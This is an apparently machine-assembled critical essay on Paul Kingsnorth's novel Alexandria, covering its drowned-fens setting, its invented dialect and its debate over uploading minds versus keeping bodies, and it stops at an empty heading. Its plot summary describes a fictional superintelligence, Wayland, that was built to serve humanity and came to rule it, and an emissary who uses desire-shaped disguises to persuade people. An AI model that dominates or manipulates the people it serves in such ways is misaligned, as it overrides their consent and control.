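# Paul Kingsnorth's novel Alexandria and its digital afterlife

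## What happens in Alexandria?

*Alexandria* is a novel by the English writer Paul Kingsnorth about a few people living in the flooded east of England roughly a thousand years from now and an emissary who wants them to give up their bodies. Graywolf published it in the United States in October 2020, and Faber published it in Britain in 2021. It is the last book in the Buckmaster trilogy, which is set in England in 1066, the present and the far future.

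The plot depends on uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer or some other medium. When the story opens, most of humanity has already uploaded, and their minds live and merge in a bodiless city called Alexandria. The novel uses the word "ascend" for giving up the body to go there. Outside fiction, uploading is a hope of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. The last holdouts in the novel defend embodiment, or living as a particular body, which they regard as part of what a person is.

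### Kingsnorth and his trilogy

Kingsnorth was an activist and journalist for many years before he published a novel. Wagner (2021), in *Paul Kingsnorth and the new climate fiction*, traces his concerns back to the 1990s, when he joined the protests against a motorway over Twyford Down. According to *Occasionally Asked Questions*, a page on Kingsnorth's website, he was deputy editor of *The Ecologist* in the late 1990s, helped found the Free West Papua Campaign in 2004, and founded the Dark Mountain Project with Dougald Hine in 2009. Dark Mountain is a movement of writers and artists who assume that industrial society will not survive the ecological damage it has done. By 2009, Kingsnorth no longer believed that campaigning could stop climate change. He later settled with his family in the west of Ireland, and in January 2021, a few months after the American edition of *Alexandria* appeared,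 he joined the Orthodox Church.

Kingsnorth did not set out to write a trilogy. By the time he had finished *The Wake* (2014), he told Rod Dreher in The American Conservative's *Paul Kingsnorth's Alexandria*, he had the idea of following one line of people in one place over two thousand years. *The Wake* follows Buccmaster of Holland, a landholder in the Lincolnshire fens who loses his home and family to the Norman invasion and takes to guerrilla war. In *Beast* (2016), a present-day Edward Buckmaster leaves his family to live alone on a moor, where he hunts a large black cat that may be a hallucination. The moor is in the west of England, so "one place" is a loose description. Jonathan Geltner, writing for Slant Books, points out that *Alexandria* covers the ground of both earlier books, starting on the eastern shore and ending in the western hills. Kingsnorth told Ellie Robins in an interview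 for Literary Hub that the first book is about culture, the second about the mind and the third about the body.

Wayland is a stronger link. In Germanic myth he is a marvellously skilled smith whom a greedy king enslaves. He takes revenge by killing the king's sons and raping his daughter, and then escapes. Buccmaster has heard about "weland" from his grandfather, believes that the smith-god has singled him out, and hears the god's voice in his head as he turns to violence. In *Alexandria*, a thousand years after our own time, Wayland is the superhuman intelligence that built the city. People brought it into the world to serve them, and it ended up ruling them. Jesse Tumblin, in Front Porch Republic's *I can not live in this world*, sees the outline of the old myth in this, since the servant ruins his masters, though here his revenge takes the form of an offer of peace.

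### The drowned fens

Kingsnorth's characters call our civilisation Atlantis and say it fell nine hundred years before the story. The seas have risen sixty metres, according to Dreher. The remaining fens are hot and wet enough for yams, sugar cane and bamboo. The Order, a small religious community that may be all that is left of embodied humanity, lives there behind a great hedge and calls its home Edg. Its members have a cloister and a Lady chapel, like a medieval monastery, and they carve tall poles in honour of the birds, which they treat as messengers and advisers. People and birds can understand each other in the novel, and Kingsnorth told Robins that he drew partly on Indo-European myths in which they once could.

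The religion mixes several traditions. Its chief figure is the Lady, and women hold authority under her. Father, the senior man, tells a younger man that this is restoring the balance after the long "age of Man". Dreher noticed that the Order's story of the Fall combines the biblical one with the myth of Odin. Verse cantos appear between the narrated chapters, and some are about a tempter named Sir Pent, who lives at the roots of the World Tree. He tells Man "For I bring gifts" in a canto quoted by Kirkwood (2022) in *Essay 4*.

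What he brings leads to the Machine, the technology that most of humanity chose over the physical world, and the Order forbids it. Aris Roussinos, in the Washington Examiner's *The black-pilled laureate of modern Britain*, quotes the rule as the members recite it: "in mind, in word, in Machine is deth". The inclusion of "word" is less odd from Kingsnorth than it would be from most novelists, since in 2019 he had published *Savage Gods*, a book about losing his trust in writing.

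The community's full name is the Nitrian Order. One Goodreads reviewer takes this as a reference to the early Christian monks of the Nitrian desert, near Alexandria in Egypt. That would fit a group that exists to stay out of a city also called Alexandria.

### Two kinds of English

Kingsnorth wrote *The Wake* in what he called a shadow tongue, a readable imitation of Old English. For *Alexandria* he meant to "go mainstream" and use standard English throughout. He told Robins that he failed because he could not have people in a rewilded Britain a thousand years from now talking like his contemporaries. As he wrote, he arrived at a simpler language, mostly by paring English back. The tenses shift because he wondered how English would change among people with a different sense of time.

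*Alexandria* is much easier to read than *The Wake*. The speakers drop "the" and the final g of "-ing", say "me" for "my", and use a few old words such as "holt" for a wood and "wight" for an animal. The spelling is phonetic, as in the complaint about the climate that "bambu is high, air full of Skito and Mij" (mosquitoes and midges). The text uses capitals for Birds, Water and Erth but not for characters' names, such as "sfia" and "lorenso". Several readers on Goodreads found the capitals random, but another took them as a mark of reverence for natural things, which seems the better explanation given who is speaking.

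The members of the Order take turns narrating, under headings that give their names. Then K, Wayland's emissary, breaks in. He is one of the "stalkers" whose task is to persuade the last humans to leave their bodies, and he writes in the English of a present-day official. Father tells an unhappy young man "there is no womyn here for you, i know", while K offers "the opportunity to ethically remove the human body from the world". Vic Peterson, in Dactyl Review's *Alexandria by Paul Kingsnorth* (2025), compares K's reports to a corporate memo. The reviewer in Kirkus Reviews' *Alexandria* could not see why the language changes. A Goodreads reader suggests that Kingsnorth gave K present-day English to show which side of the argument is winning today.

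### The plot

When the story begins, the Order has shrunk from about thirty people to seven. The elders are mother and father, who have no other names. Yrvidian, an old man close to death, is the community's dreamer. Sfia and her husband Nzil, a carver, have a daughter, El. The seventh member is Lorenso, a young man with no partner. Wagner and The Spectator Australia's *Not long for this Erth* (2021) both give the count as seven. Peterson mentions five surviving members, the number left after Yrvidian dies early in the book and Lorenso leaves.

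Other discrepancies are harder to settle. The Spectator Australia describes El as a teenager, while the blog post Faith, Fiction, Friends' *"Alexandria" by Paul Kingsnorth* (2022) says she is five. Wagner's description of a little girl with a bluntly childlike voice fits the younger age better. Wagner also describes Lorenso as an interloper, while Publishers Weekly's *Alexandria* (2020) calls him the grown son of the two elders, perhaps because the reviewer took the titles "mother" and "father" literally.

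Lorenso and Sfia are having an affair, which is serious in such a small group. Father tells Lorenso that the bond between Sfia and Nzil must hold "or things fall", and that his frustration is a stone he will have to chew. El has seen a cat near a tree and goes back every day to look for it. The adults know that a red stalker is close.

Yrvidian then dreams of swans, which vanished long ago. An old prophecy holds that the city will fall when they return. To find out whether the dream is true, father has to travel west by canoe and ask the birds. Lorenso, whom Sfia has turned away, goes too. According to The Spectator Australia, the two men set out together, but according to Faith, Fiction, Friends, father leaves first and Lorenso follows. Either way, the Order has split in two, and K can work on its members separately.

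He first appears to people as something they want. He appeared to El as her cat. He comes to Lorenso as Sfia and to the elders as youth itself, according to the critic in Church Life Journal. He then shows his own form, which is humanlike but skinless, and begins to argue. He does not use force, and he says he cannot lie. He has a personal interest in the outcome, because he has never seen the city and may enter it for good only when he has filled his quota of converts.

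Lorenso is the first to give way and ascend. He has the least to keep him, since the only woman he could love belongs to another household and his body has become a torment. K has a harder time with Sfia. Their debate, which K records as a transcript, is the novel's longest statement of each side's case. She comes close to him while he talks, which unsettles him.

Then Wayland, who has been in constant contact with K, stops answering K's reports, and the city seems to have gone as well. The fullest account of what follows comes from readers on Goodreads, so some details may be wrong. People who live on boats take El away. Nzil, who has now lost his daughter, gives up and agrees to ascend, but Wayland has already fallen and the procedure goes wrong. K reports that a mind, presumably Nzil's, has left its body and failed to arrive: "I cannot say where he went".

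K now has no master and nowhere to go, and his only company is the people he came to remove. Their home floods. He spends time with father and changes his opinion of the Order. "I see how they stick to everything, especially to each other", he writes, in a passage that Tumblin quotes in Front Porch Republic. El comes back from the boat people. The last scenes take place on a hill that the characters call "Avlon". Geltner concludes that it must be Glastonbury Tor, the Somerset hill linked in legend to King Arthur, and Roussinos states this as fact.

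### What the ending means

Wayland speaks once more at the end of the novel, and critics disagree about what happens to him. Wagner sees the Earth as a great animal that seems to rise in its own defence and consume Wayland and his works. The Kirkus Reviews critic describes him as "dead or just not listening". The critic in Church Life Journal says he returns in triumph as a presiding spirit, something like the Brahman of Hindu thought, and urges the survivors to "abandon maps".

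Much of this conflict disappears if Wayland is distinguished from the city he built. The city falls, and K loses contact with its ruler. Later a nonhuman voice addresses the survivors. In Slant Books, Geltner also quotes the voice telling them to "let go of your story", but he does not name the speaker. One Goodreads reader identifies the speaker as Wayland and interprets him as the mind of the Earth. In this reading, the city was like a dam that held countless minds out of the natural cycle, and the flood is the dam bursting. Wagner's version therefore fits the city but probably not Wayland, and the Kirkus critic's version describes K's predicament better than the final pages. Other Goodreads readers finished the book unsure whether they had understood it.

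Critics also differ over whether the ending is hopeful. Kirkus Reviews calls it "oddly optimistic", and Roussinos finds a fragile hope in it. *The Word and the Machine* (Front Porch Republic, 2025) goes further and finds a Christian image of hope under a pagan surface. Tumblin, writing in the same magazine in 2021, thought the imagination behind the work was still pagan, and he compared the trilogy's idea of history to Ragnarök, the doom of the gods in Norse myth. He did find hope in the survivors' refusal to give up on one another.

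Geltner thinks the world of the novel ends in order to begin again. The Goodreads reader's summary supports him. In it, a strange light comes from the north, and father and Wayland talk about the close of one cycle and the start of the next. Kingsnorth does not show what the next cycle is like.

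## What does the city offer, and why do some people refuse it?

### What Wayland is

The characters disagree about where Wayland came from. The Order teaches that people built him to think and run everything for them. But according to the "sermon of the mother", quoted in The Spectator Australia, he "was daemon" and began to do his own bidding instead of theirs. K, by contrast, holds that people "called" Wayland more than they made him, and that the "fabric of the world itself" serves as his circuitry. Jesse Tumblin, who describes K's version in Front Porch Republic, thinks it puts Wayland beyond artificial intelligence, since he is not really an artefact.

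If the Order is right, people are to blame both for wanting a servant to do their thinking and for building one they could not control. In K's account, people never had control. They were reckless to let in a mind whose purposes they did not know, but Wayland is responsible for those purposes. The two stories differ less than they seem to, because "daemon" means a spirit and is an odd word for a machine.

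Critics disagree about Wayland's origin. Wagner writes that humans created Wayland, who then came to dominate them. Rhys Laverty, in Mere Orthodoxy, thinks the book's ending settles the question more or less in K's favor. He reads Wayland as a kind of pantheistic god who existed before the machines and used them to take the Earth as his body. Publishers Weekly also noted that Wayland seems to be an AI until his true nature emerges. The Order is therefore probably wrong about his origin, though Vic Peterson complains in Dactyl Review that Kingsnorth never fully reveals who or what Alexandria is.

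On either account, the demand came from humans. K says that as the city became more accessible, "everyone wanted in". Kingsnorth took a similar view of the present when he told Robins that the machine now eating the world is "a manifestation of us".

### K's case for leaving the body

Wayland wants to save the Earth by taking human bodies off it, and he wants people to agree to this. Most people agreed. K explains that those who faced a "hardscrabble in dying soil" or life in a lawless megacity slum saw no reason to carry on longer than necessary.

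He describes the city most fully in the argument with Sfia, part of which Church Life Journal prints. He compares the minds there to particles. They attract and feed one another, merge, and evolve without end. Everything is "transparent like glass", everyone is equal, and "kinks in individual minds are evened out by exposure to the whole". He promises Sfia that the whole is more productive than she could imagine.

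K also presents himself as a preview of what the city offers. In a speech that Aris Roussinos quotes in the Washington Examiner, he says, "I have no sex, no race, no tribe", then adds family, home and history to the list before concluding, "Thus, I am liberated." He says that many humans were like him by the end, and that for a while this was a project among some of the elites. To Laverty, K sounds like two present-day figures, the technology developer selling a virtual world and the environmentalist who thinks the planet would do better without people.

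K's speeches add up to an argument of five steps:

1. Violence and greed come from the human body.
2. Neither reform nor a return to simple living can cure them.
3. A mind can leave its body and survive.
4. In the city, merged minds are equal, transparent to one another and at peace.
5. Each person should therefore ascend, for their own sake and for the Earth's.

If human bodies do the damage, removing them helps the birds whether or not the minds survive. But K's claim to be acting ethically depends on the third step, that the minds do survive. Otherwise he would be going door to door recommending suicide, and Publishers Weekly comes close to describing it that way when it says he wants people "to kill their physical bodies".

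### Is the body to blame for violence?

K calls the body "a crime against the human mind" and against other forms of life. In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he tells Lorenso that man took power over all life, and that Lorenso has now seen a little of what this amounted to. The historical record supports his charge, as Kingsnorth acknowledged to Robins. He called human history "a grotesque parade of violence" and said that the industrial wars of the twentieth century differed only in scale from what Nero and Genghis Khan did.

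He also remarked that everything else in nature is violent, "from cows to coyotes". This is awkward for K, because coyotes have bodies and appetites too, yet they have not flooded the fens. Human beings did that with planning, tools and ambition, which belong to the mind at least as much as to the body, and K proposes to keep the mind. K would need to show that ambition disappears with the body, but his boast about the city's productivity suggests that it does not.

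Kingsnorth also defended people to Robins, saying that keeping animals on a few acres in Ireland had led him to think humans are almost the only creatures interested in caring for intelligences other than their own. No other species tries to conserve another or sets up charities for orphaned hedgehogs. K could reply, mostly correctly, that hedgehogs would need less help if there were no people.

K is more convincing when he attacks the Order's remedy, which he mocks as "a kind of regressive paradisiacal primitivism", the belief that people can become innocent again by giving up literacy and complex technology and talking to the birds. The Order has done all this, yet it still has to deal with an affair and a furious young man. Kingsnorth partly agrees with K. He told Robins that a primeval communion between humanity and the rest of life probably once existed, but that modern people can have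 it only "in memory or longing".

Even so, a few people with canoes and yams can do very little harm to the sea. Even if simple living doesn't make people good, it can keep the damage small. To rule out simple living, K has to argue that any surviving humans would eventually rebuild the Machine, and his only possible evidence is that humans built it once.

Robins asked Kingsnorth how close K's view of violence was to his own. Kingsnorth rejected K's view. "There have been cultures with no word for war", he said, and there are people with no war in their hearts, though getting there takes a tremendous effort of will and nobody can manage it alone. One such culture is enough to refute the claim that humans can never move beyond violence, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that most of them won't. Kingsnorth had already conceded that the peaceful societies are few and "tend to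 prove the rule". The novel offers a more hopeful case at the end, when the survivors and K find another group of people who, in Laverty's summary, live in balance with the Earth.

### Would the same person arrive?

K tells Sfia to take the mind out of its "clumsy, messy shell" so that "the spark is released", as if a mind could leave its body. Kingsnorth told Rod Dreher of The American Conservative that the hope of living for ever in silicon is "a twisted echo of the Christian story", and K's spark sounds much like a soul. K even suggests that God intended the city.

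Real proposals for uploading involve recording the structure of a brain, not a spark, in enough detail for a computer to reproduce what the brain does. In 2025 the science had got as far as *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, in which the MICrONS Consortium mapped the wiring in about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, roughly a millionth of the volume of a human brain.

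In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers compares several ways engineers might upload a whole person. If they scan a brain without harming it and then start up the copy, the original person is still there, so the copy seems to be somebody else. It is hard to see how killing the original would turn the copy into him. But if they replace his brain a little at a time with parts that do the same job, and he stays awake and himself throughout, no single replacement seems to end his life. Chalmers was fairly confident that a person would survive gradual replacement, but unsure whether he would survive a scan that destroys the brain.

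As K describes ascending, the mind comes out and the body is finished, so it seems doubtful that the person survives. K can't settle this, because he has never been inside the city. He is unable to lie, but that only stops him from saying what he believes to be false, so he could be sincerely wrong about every person he has sent there.

Two lines of verse near the end of the novel reject his assumption: "no mind without body / no body without Earth". If Laverty is right that Wayland took the Earth as his body, this rule holds in a way even for the minds in the city, because they had given up their own bodies but were living in his.

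### Sfia's reply

Even if someone survived the journey, the city would then change them. Chalmers's gradual replacement is reassuring because the resulting mind thinks, remembers and loves as it did before. Evening out the kinks changes those things. K does not tell Sfia what counts as a kink. She loves one child more than all others, and has had to choose between her husband and her lover. It is hard to imagine these attachments lasting in a world of complete equality and transparency, and harder to say what would then be left of Sfia.

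Couples grow alike, and few adults would want back the mind they had at fifteen, so a defender of the city could point out that people lose some of their individuality all the time. But a couple is still two people who can object to each other. K's equality and peace might be easy to achieve only because there would be no separate people left to be unequal or to fight.

Sfia moves close to K and, rather than arguing about copies and originals, tells him that he is afraid of his own skin, the "outline of yourself". He thinks whatever limits him denies him. "You do not see that bounds are what make you", she says. "We push against them, and they make us sing!"

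Sfia's answer is better than a defence of the simple life would have been, because it addresses the most attractive part of K's offer. K promises to remove everything that separates one mind from another. Sfia replies that people exist only because they are separate. If she is right, there would be no humans in what K describes as pure human potential. A mother, for example, can hold her daughter only because they are not the same person.

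Her argument does not show that every limit is worth keeping. Yrvidian's failing body is also a limit, and it does not make him sing. Lorenso's misery comes partly from being a young man and partly from a rule the Order imposes. Sfia, who has broken that rule with him, knows that people push against some bounds to get past them. Kingsnorth put the question more loosely to Dreher, asking "to what degree" people should live within nature's bounds, and traced the problem back to the first crop and the first axe. The Order farms and carves, so it has already crossed that line. It needs a way to distinguish the limits that make a person from those that only hurt, and Sfia does not provide one.

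### The charge of essentialism

Her reply assumes that human beings have an essential nature, and some critics thought Kingsnorth took this idea too far. Publishers Weekly complained of "awkward attempts at gender essentialism", the belief that men and women have different, unchanging natures. It quoted the line "i am woman. i am blood" and another about men's bodies "singin" when they kill. Characters speak these lines, though, and Robins observed that the novel explicitly examines how much of a person is essence and how much is construct. The issue is still close to the book's main argument, since the first freedom K lists is being neither male nor female.

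When Robins raised the criticism, Kingsnorth accepted that some kinds of racial and cultural essentialism are dangerous. He said he had a personal stake in the barriers against them because he has a mixed-race family and lives in a country not his own. But he still believed that some things have an essence, including gravity, a mountain and the human soul. If nothing did, he argued, nature would be endlessly malleable and people would be free to remake the Earth and themselves as they liked. "Why not just upload our minds to the cloud and live forever?" he asked.

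Someone could refuse to be uploaded without believing in a human essence. She might think that the person who woke up in the cloud would be somebody else, or she might like the life she has. Believing that people need bodies also doesn't commit anyone to a view of what men and women are each like. Kingsnorth's argument works against the position that human beings can be absolutely anything, but few of his critics would recognise that position as theirs.

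He had little to add about the sexes. He told Robins that men commit the overwhelming share of violence in almost every culture, and inferred that violence is "some universal drive" and not a social construct. Such a widespread pattern is evidence of a drive, but it does not show how much of the difference between men and women is inborn or justify the lines that the reviewer disliked.

K is also an essentialist, because his plan makes sense only if people will always be violent while they have bodies, whereas Kingsnorth insists here that people can change. Kingsnorth can believe this and still believe in human nature if that nature is a set of tendencies people can resist. That seems to be roughly his view, but he then needs to say which tendencies people should resist and which they should accept.

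### Can anyone consent to K's offer?

Wayland's plan is supposed to differ from extermination because people choose it, but K's disguises make this distinction harder to accept. When one of his targets asks how the disguises fit with his inability to lie, K replies, in Tumblin's paraphrase, that the desires are real and that nothing could be more real than seeing them made manifest.

The answer is clever but poor. Lorenso's longing is real, but the woman in front of him is not Sfia, and Sfia will not be waiting for him in the city. K shows him what he wants, then offers to stop him wanting it. The Order's warning about Wayland describes this almost exactly: "he will give you what you most seek, and then you will be trapped".

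In K's favour, he drops his disguise before making his argument, so Lorenso knows whom he is dealing with when he decides. Lorenso's unhappiness does not cancel his consent either. If it did, nobody in pain could agree to an operation. The people who left the slums for the city also faced a bad alternative that K had not personally created.

The bigger problem is that K's converts cannot find out enough before they decide. None of them comes back to report on the city or to change their mind. Near the end he tells the humans that "the results of your actions are never clear until they cannot be reversed". He means this as a sad fact about people, but it also describes ascending well. El, who met K in the form of a cat, is a small child, and under any reasonable account of consent she is too young to make this decision. Sfia accuses him to his face of trying to take her girl away.

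### What became of the city

For a long time the plan seems to suit the Earth. Kingsnorth described the setting to Robins as a "post-industrial, rewilded Britain", and K could fairly claim some credit for that. But Wayland comes to think he made a mistake. In a last exchange with father, which Laverty quotes, he admits that by locking human minds away he broke a cycle and denied "the great thought its fuel". He says "Alexandria was a dam", the same comparison that one Goodreads reader drew.

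He says that the Earth needed human minds in circulation and that K was wrong to think it would be better off without them. This carries great weight within the novel, but a reader who does not believe that the planet thinks has no reason to abandon K's argument just because a fictional god has abandoned it.

The city's end should worry that reader more. Partway through the book, an earthquake cuts K's link to Wayland's physical hub, and Laverty infers that the hub was destroyed along with the billions of minds in the city. People in bodies die easily, but they are scattered, and what kills one village usually spares the next. Merging removed that protection and left almost nobody outside who could have told Wayland he was wrong. The Order is still alive because it never joined. K depended on Wayland for his orders and even his disguises, and without the link he cannot find out whether anyone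 he sent to the city still exists.

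## Does the novel give both sides a fair hearing?

K loses the argument partly because of an earthquake. Nobody in the Order persuades him that the city is a bad place. Wayland stops answering, and K has nothing left to offer. Critics disagree about whether Kingsnorth was exploring a hard question or preaching an answer he already had. Kingsnorth's web page for the novel includes praise that reflects both views. The Financial Times found in it "some of the most urgent questions of this millennium", and the Daily Mail found "a simple moral: sink or swim".

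### A question or a sermon?

Jesse Tumblin made the best case for the first view in Front Porch Republic in 2021. He points out that Kingsnorth never shows, in material terms, that the city is worse than staying behind with "dying bodies, a dying society, and a dying earth". He draws a comparison with Jack Vance's *The Eyes of the Overworld*, in which people living in filth work for decades to earn a magic eye that makes their shanties look like palaces. The palaces are false, but it is easy to see why someone would want the eye. Tumblin also recalls J. R. R. Tolkien's complaint that critics of fantasy confuse a prisoner's escape with a deserter's flight. He thinks ascending could be either, depending on your perspective.

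In 2020 Kingsnorth told Robins that he writes novels to work out what his worldview is, "and sometimes to argue with myself about it". He said that he would write op-eds if he wanted to tell people what to think, and that both sides in *Alexandria* find that "their worldview has holes in". He also told Rod Dreher of The American Conservative that year that the book was "designed to have this argument out at length", partly so that he could make up his own mind.

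But that argument was about whether people need religious faith. He seems to have been surer of his view on leaving the body. In the same interview he calls the prospect of remaking the human body "terrifying", and he says one of the novel's themes is that "if you don't worship what is greater than you, you'll end up worshipping yourself". That theme clearly favours the side that wants to stay in the body. But an author who is certain of his answer can still write a good opponent, so the interviews don't settle whether the novel is fair to both sides.

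The critics who felt preached at had different complaints. Publishers Weekly said in 2020 that the novel "pummels the reader with a pessimistic view of the human condition", in which greed, violence and bigotry are essential to human nature. This is K's view rather than Kingsnorth's, but the reviewer may still be right about the effect, because the Order is gloomy about people too, as the line about men's bodies singing when they kill suggests. The two sides agree on much of what is wrong with people but disagree about the remedy. The choice between merging with a god and living without machines also leaves out what most people want, which is to keep their bodies and still have modern medicine.

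In Dactyl Review, Vic Peterson objects to the pages of exposition on how globalisation turned into a technological frenzy and ended in the city, where he felt he was in the hands of "a pamphleteer rather than an artist". He does not mind Kingsnorth having a message, since he found two later essays about the author's religious life moving, but he dislikes being lectured in a novel. He thinks Kingsnorth is at his best when the prose turns into poetry, as in the refrain about the swans. The reviewer in The Spectator Australia had a similar reaction in 2021, catching "the scent of allegory" in the mother's sermon and wishing the book were half as long. The lectures on history do not leave the question of the body open, because they present the city unfavourably, as the last stage of globalisation.

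Wagner, also writing in 2021, called the trilogy a remarkable project but thought its design, with a living Earth rising against Wayland, risked looking "over-schematic". She added that, without the headings that name them, the members of the Order other than El would be hard to tell apart. This is a serious criticism because Sfia's case against the city rests on people being separate, and Kingsnorth has not given that case much support if the Order's members sound alike. Seven people who live together and share a religion would probably talk alike, but they would still notice and want different things, as El does. She tells the adults that she wants to see everything in the big world and does not want it all "to be nice", a line The Spectator Australia's reviewer singled out.

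### How much of Kingsnorth is in K?

Aris Roussinos, who calls Kingsnorth England's greatest living writer, argued in the Washington Examiner in 2020 that K is Kingsnorth's "first, sustained assault against liberalism as well as tech utopianism". K promises "total equality" and a world without war, hatred, starvation or superstition. When the humans refuse, he calls them "ludicrous, childish, reactionary" and grows shriller as he goes on.

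Roussinos enjoys this, but it is a bad sign for anyone hoping to hear the other side at its best. In speeches like the one where he boasts of having "no tastes, no opinions", K describes his position as an enemy would. Most real transhumanists want longer lives so that they can have more of what they love, and few of them would make that boast.

Roussinos also sees Kingsnorth's own doubts in K's mockery of the Order. Kingsnorth cuts hay with a scythe and has written about his home-made compost toilet, so when K sneers at the hope that you can "ease yourself back down into the mud", he is sneering at the author's way of life. Kingsnorth's interviews support this reading. K insists that there is no going back, and Kingsnorth told Dreher that going back "is never possible". But Kingsnorth draws a different conclusion from K. He said people have to "go through" the breakdown of modern life and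 find better values on the other side.

K's account of what humanity did to the planet is also close to Kingsnorth's. Doug Meyer (2021), a sympathetic reader who reviewed the novel for The Canyon Country Zephyr, welcomed K's clarity about humanity's "planet-changing genetic flaws" and scoffed only at his sales pitch. Meyer even strengthens K's case by doubting that people could live simply for ever. He cites Jared Diamond's argument in *Guns, Germs and Steel* that farming grew out of decisions whose consequences nobody foresaw. Another Order might drift into farming the same way.

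K says much of what Kingsnorth believes about the past and then recommends something Kingsnorth finds horrifying. This helps explain why Publishers Weekly took K's pessimism for the book's. It also explains why Roussinos hears Kingsnorth's essay-writing voice in K, even though Kingsnorth is attacking that character. Roussinos says this voice threatens at times "to break the novel's spell".

A novel can give an opponent true things to say without treating that side fairly. Tumblin compares K to the Satan of Nathaniel Hawthorne's story "Young Goodman Brown", who wears down a Puritan's resistance by revealing that people he respects have already sold their souls. A devil in a story like that needs good arguments to be tempting, but the reader still knows that he should be refused.

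### K's change of mind

In *Alexandria*, K comes to doubt his own side instead of simply losing the debate and disappearing. The New Yorker, in a brief notice, said his "crisis of belief" "drives the book into unexpected territory". In Mere Orthodoxy, Rhys Laverty writes that K at first resents what is left of his human flesh but comes to accept tiredness, weakness and grief. When he and El have both been abandoned, K writes, "I feel it now. I can feel what she lacks." Laverty says K smiles for the first time at the end, among the survivors.

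This makes K a fuller character than most of the people he came to collect, but the novel still doesn't treat the two sides equally. Lorenso and Nzil accept the city when their lives have fallen apart, and neither reports back from it. K goes the other way and comes to life. The novel would have tested his case more fairly if it had included a contented person who chose to ascend, or a voice from inside the city.

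His conversion does not answer his old arguments, either. He has lost his master and has nowhere else to go, so almost any company would look better to him. He does learn that the humans' lives mean something to them, which he admits he had never given "any serious thought". That is a good reason to stop hunting them, but it has no bearing on whether a mind can survive without its body, or on whether people will ruin the Earth again if they get the chance.

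The Order has to give something up too. The voice that addresses the survivors says that "all you think is a story", which must include the Order's teaching about the Lady as well as K's talk of progress. Robins thought the novel arrived at "a new synthesis between body and mind". Kingsnorth can therefore fairly say that both worldviews have holes.

The novel leaves K's case weaker than the Order's, because Kingsnorth is fairer to K in the debates than in the plot. The city falls, as the Order's prophecy said it would, and Wayland admits that building it was a mistake. According to Laverty's references, the lines denying that a mind can exist without a body follow a page later. Tumblin is right that Kingsnorth never shows life in the city to be bad. Someone who left a slum for it might have had nine hundred years there instead of a few miserable ones, and would have been better off even if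 an earthquake ended that life. But a reader who finishes the book thinking that the city was a good idea has to disagree with its builder.

### Does the ending work?

A reader can think the debate fair and still dislike the ending. The Church Life Journal review admires the novel's language and its feeling for time, but calls the ending "by far the weakest part of the book". Until then, the tension comes from whether the last humans will survive K's offers. Wayland's return replaces that question with "a larger and largely incoherent mystery".

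The critic thinks this had to happen. Drawing on the literary scholar Frank Kermode's view that people need endings to give shape to what comes before, the critic argues that a plot cannot resolve itself from within and needs a larger setting to show what its events were for. In a Christian story, God can provide that setting because he stands outside the world and can redeem it. A pantheist identifies God with the world, so there is nothing outside it to appeal to. The critic sees the same lack in the Order's advice to Lorenso. The Order tells him he must put up with his suffering but gives him no hope of redemption, and he leaves for the city.

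The critic's explanation of Lorenso is persuasive, but the general argument claims too much. The critic calls the book's pantheist values "anti-metaphysical", yet pantheism is a claim about what the world ultimately is. A story can also resolve from within by completing a cycle. Wayland's confession that the city was a dam explains why it had to fail and what its failure sets free. Readers can find this coherent without believing it about the real Earth. The critic's better point is that the novel changes the subject. K spends most of his time asking people to choose, and then an earthquake and a flood remove most of the choices.

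Kirkus Reviews found the end "oddly optimistic", which does not really contradict Church Life Journal, because an ending can be both incoherent and hopeful. Roussinos links the "fragile note of hope" he hears to the author's "own Christian awakening", but Kingsnorth had probably finished the novel before that awakening, during a long search that had taken him through Zen Buddhism and neo-paganism. He told Dreher that the pull towards Christianity came in 2020 and took him entirely by surprise. He told Robins in 2020 that he had written nothing of substance since spring 2019, and Robins understood that he had given up writing after finishing *Alexandria*.

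The Irish Examiner's *Embracing annihilation in the face of a doomed Earth* gives the bleakest reading, recommending the trilogy to readers who can "look annihilation in the face and welcome it to the world". The reviewer pictures Kingsnorth waiting under his pine trees for nature to recover without mankind. That is close to K's original mission, but in the last chapters Wayland decides that the Earth needs human minds, and the survivors find more people. Kirkus Reviews and Roussinos are more accurate, though the hope they describe is for a small number of people after a very large number have died.

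### Older versions of the story

Reviewers, including Kirkus Reviews and Wagner, often compare *Alexandria* to Russell Hoban's *Riddley Walker* (1980), which Kingwell (2026), in *OMAC YOUR ENTHUSIASM (1)*, calls a "post-apocalyptic linguistic-puzzle novel". Hoban's narrator, a boy in Kent long after a nuclear war, tells his story in his own broken-down English. John Clute, in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Kingsnorth, Paul*, goes further, calling Kingsnorth's future English "inevitably derived" from Hoban's. Kingsnorth says the dialect grew as he wrote, which may be true of the details, but by 2020 no novelist could try this in Hoban's part of England without inviting the comparison. The two books use the device differently. Hoban's characters are trying to recover the secret of gunpowder, while Kingsnorth's Order forbids that kind of knowledge and has to defend the ban against a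 narrator who talks like us.

Clute also finds much of the story recognisable. He says a "more traditional sf topos gradually dominates", in which posthuman agents of an AI urge ordinary survivors to transcend their condition. He thinks the intensity of the telling partly makes up for this. The flooded setting has a long history too. Wagner mentions J. G. Ballard's *The Drowned World* (1962), and The Spectator Australia's reviewer cites Richard Jefferies's *After London* (1885).

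E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) may be the closest precedent for the plot. Laverty notes that Kingsnorth acknowledges Forster as one of his sources for the term "the Machine". In the story, almost everyone lives underground in separate cells, and a Machine supplies all their needs. When it breaks down they die, but a few exiles survive on the surface. The story also has a believer, Vashti, who sees her mistake only as the Machine collapses, and she dies with it. K, the believer in Kingsnorth's novel, outlives his machine and has to learn to live with the people he came to remove.

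## How does the novel compare with what Kingsnorth later wrote about AI?

Kingsnorth wrote about Wayland in *Alexandria* before he wrote his essays on AI, though the novel can look like a fictional version of them. His interview with Robins suggests that he had finished the novel by spring 2019. He turned to Christianity in 2020 and described his conversion the next year in *The Cross and the Machine*, an essay for the religious magazine First Things. The public had never used anything like ChatGPT before its release in November 2022. Kingsnorth published "The Universal", his main essay on AI, in 2023, and *Against the Machine*, a nonfiction book based on his essays, in September 2025.

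### Limits, but no AI

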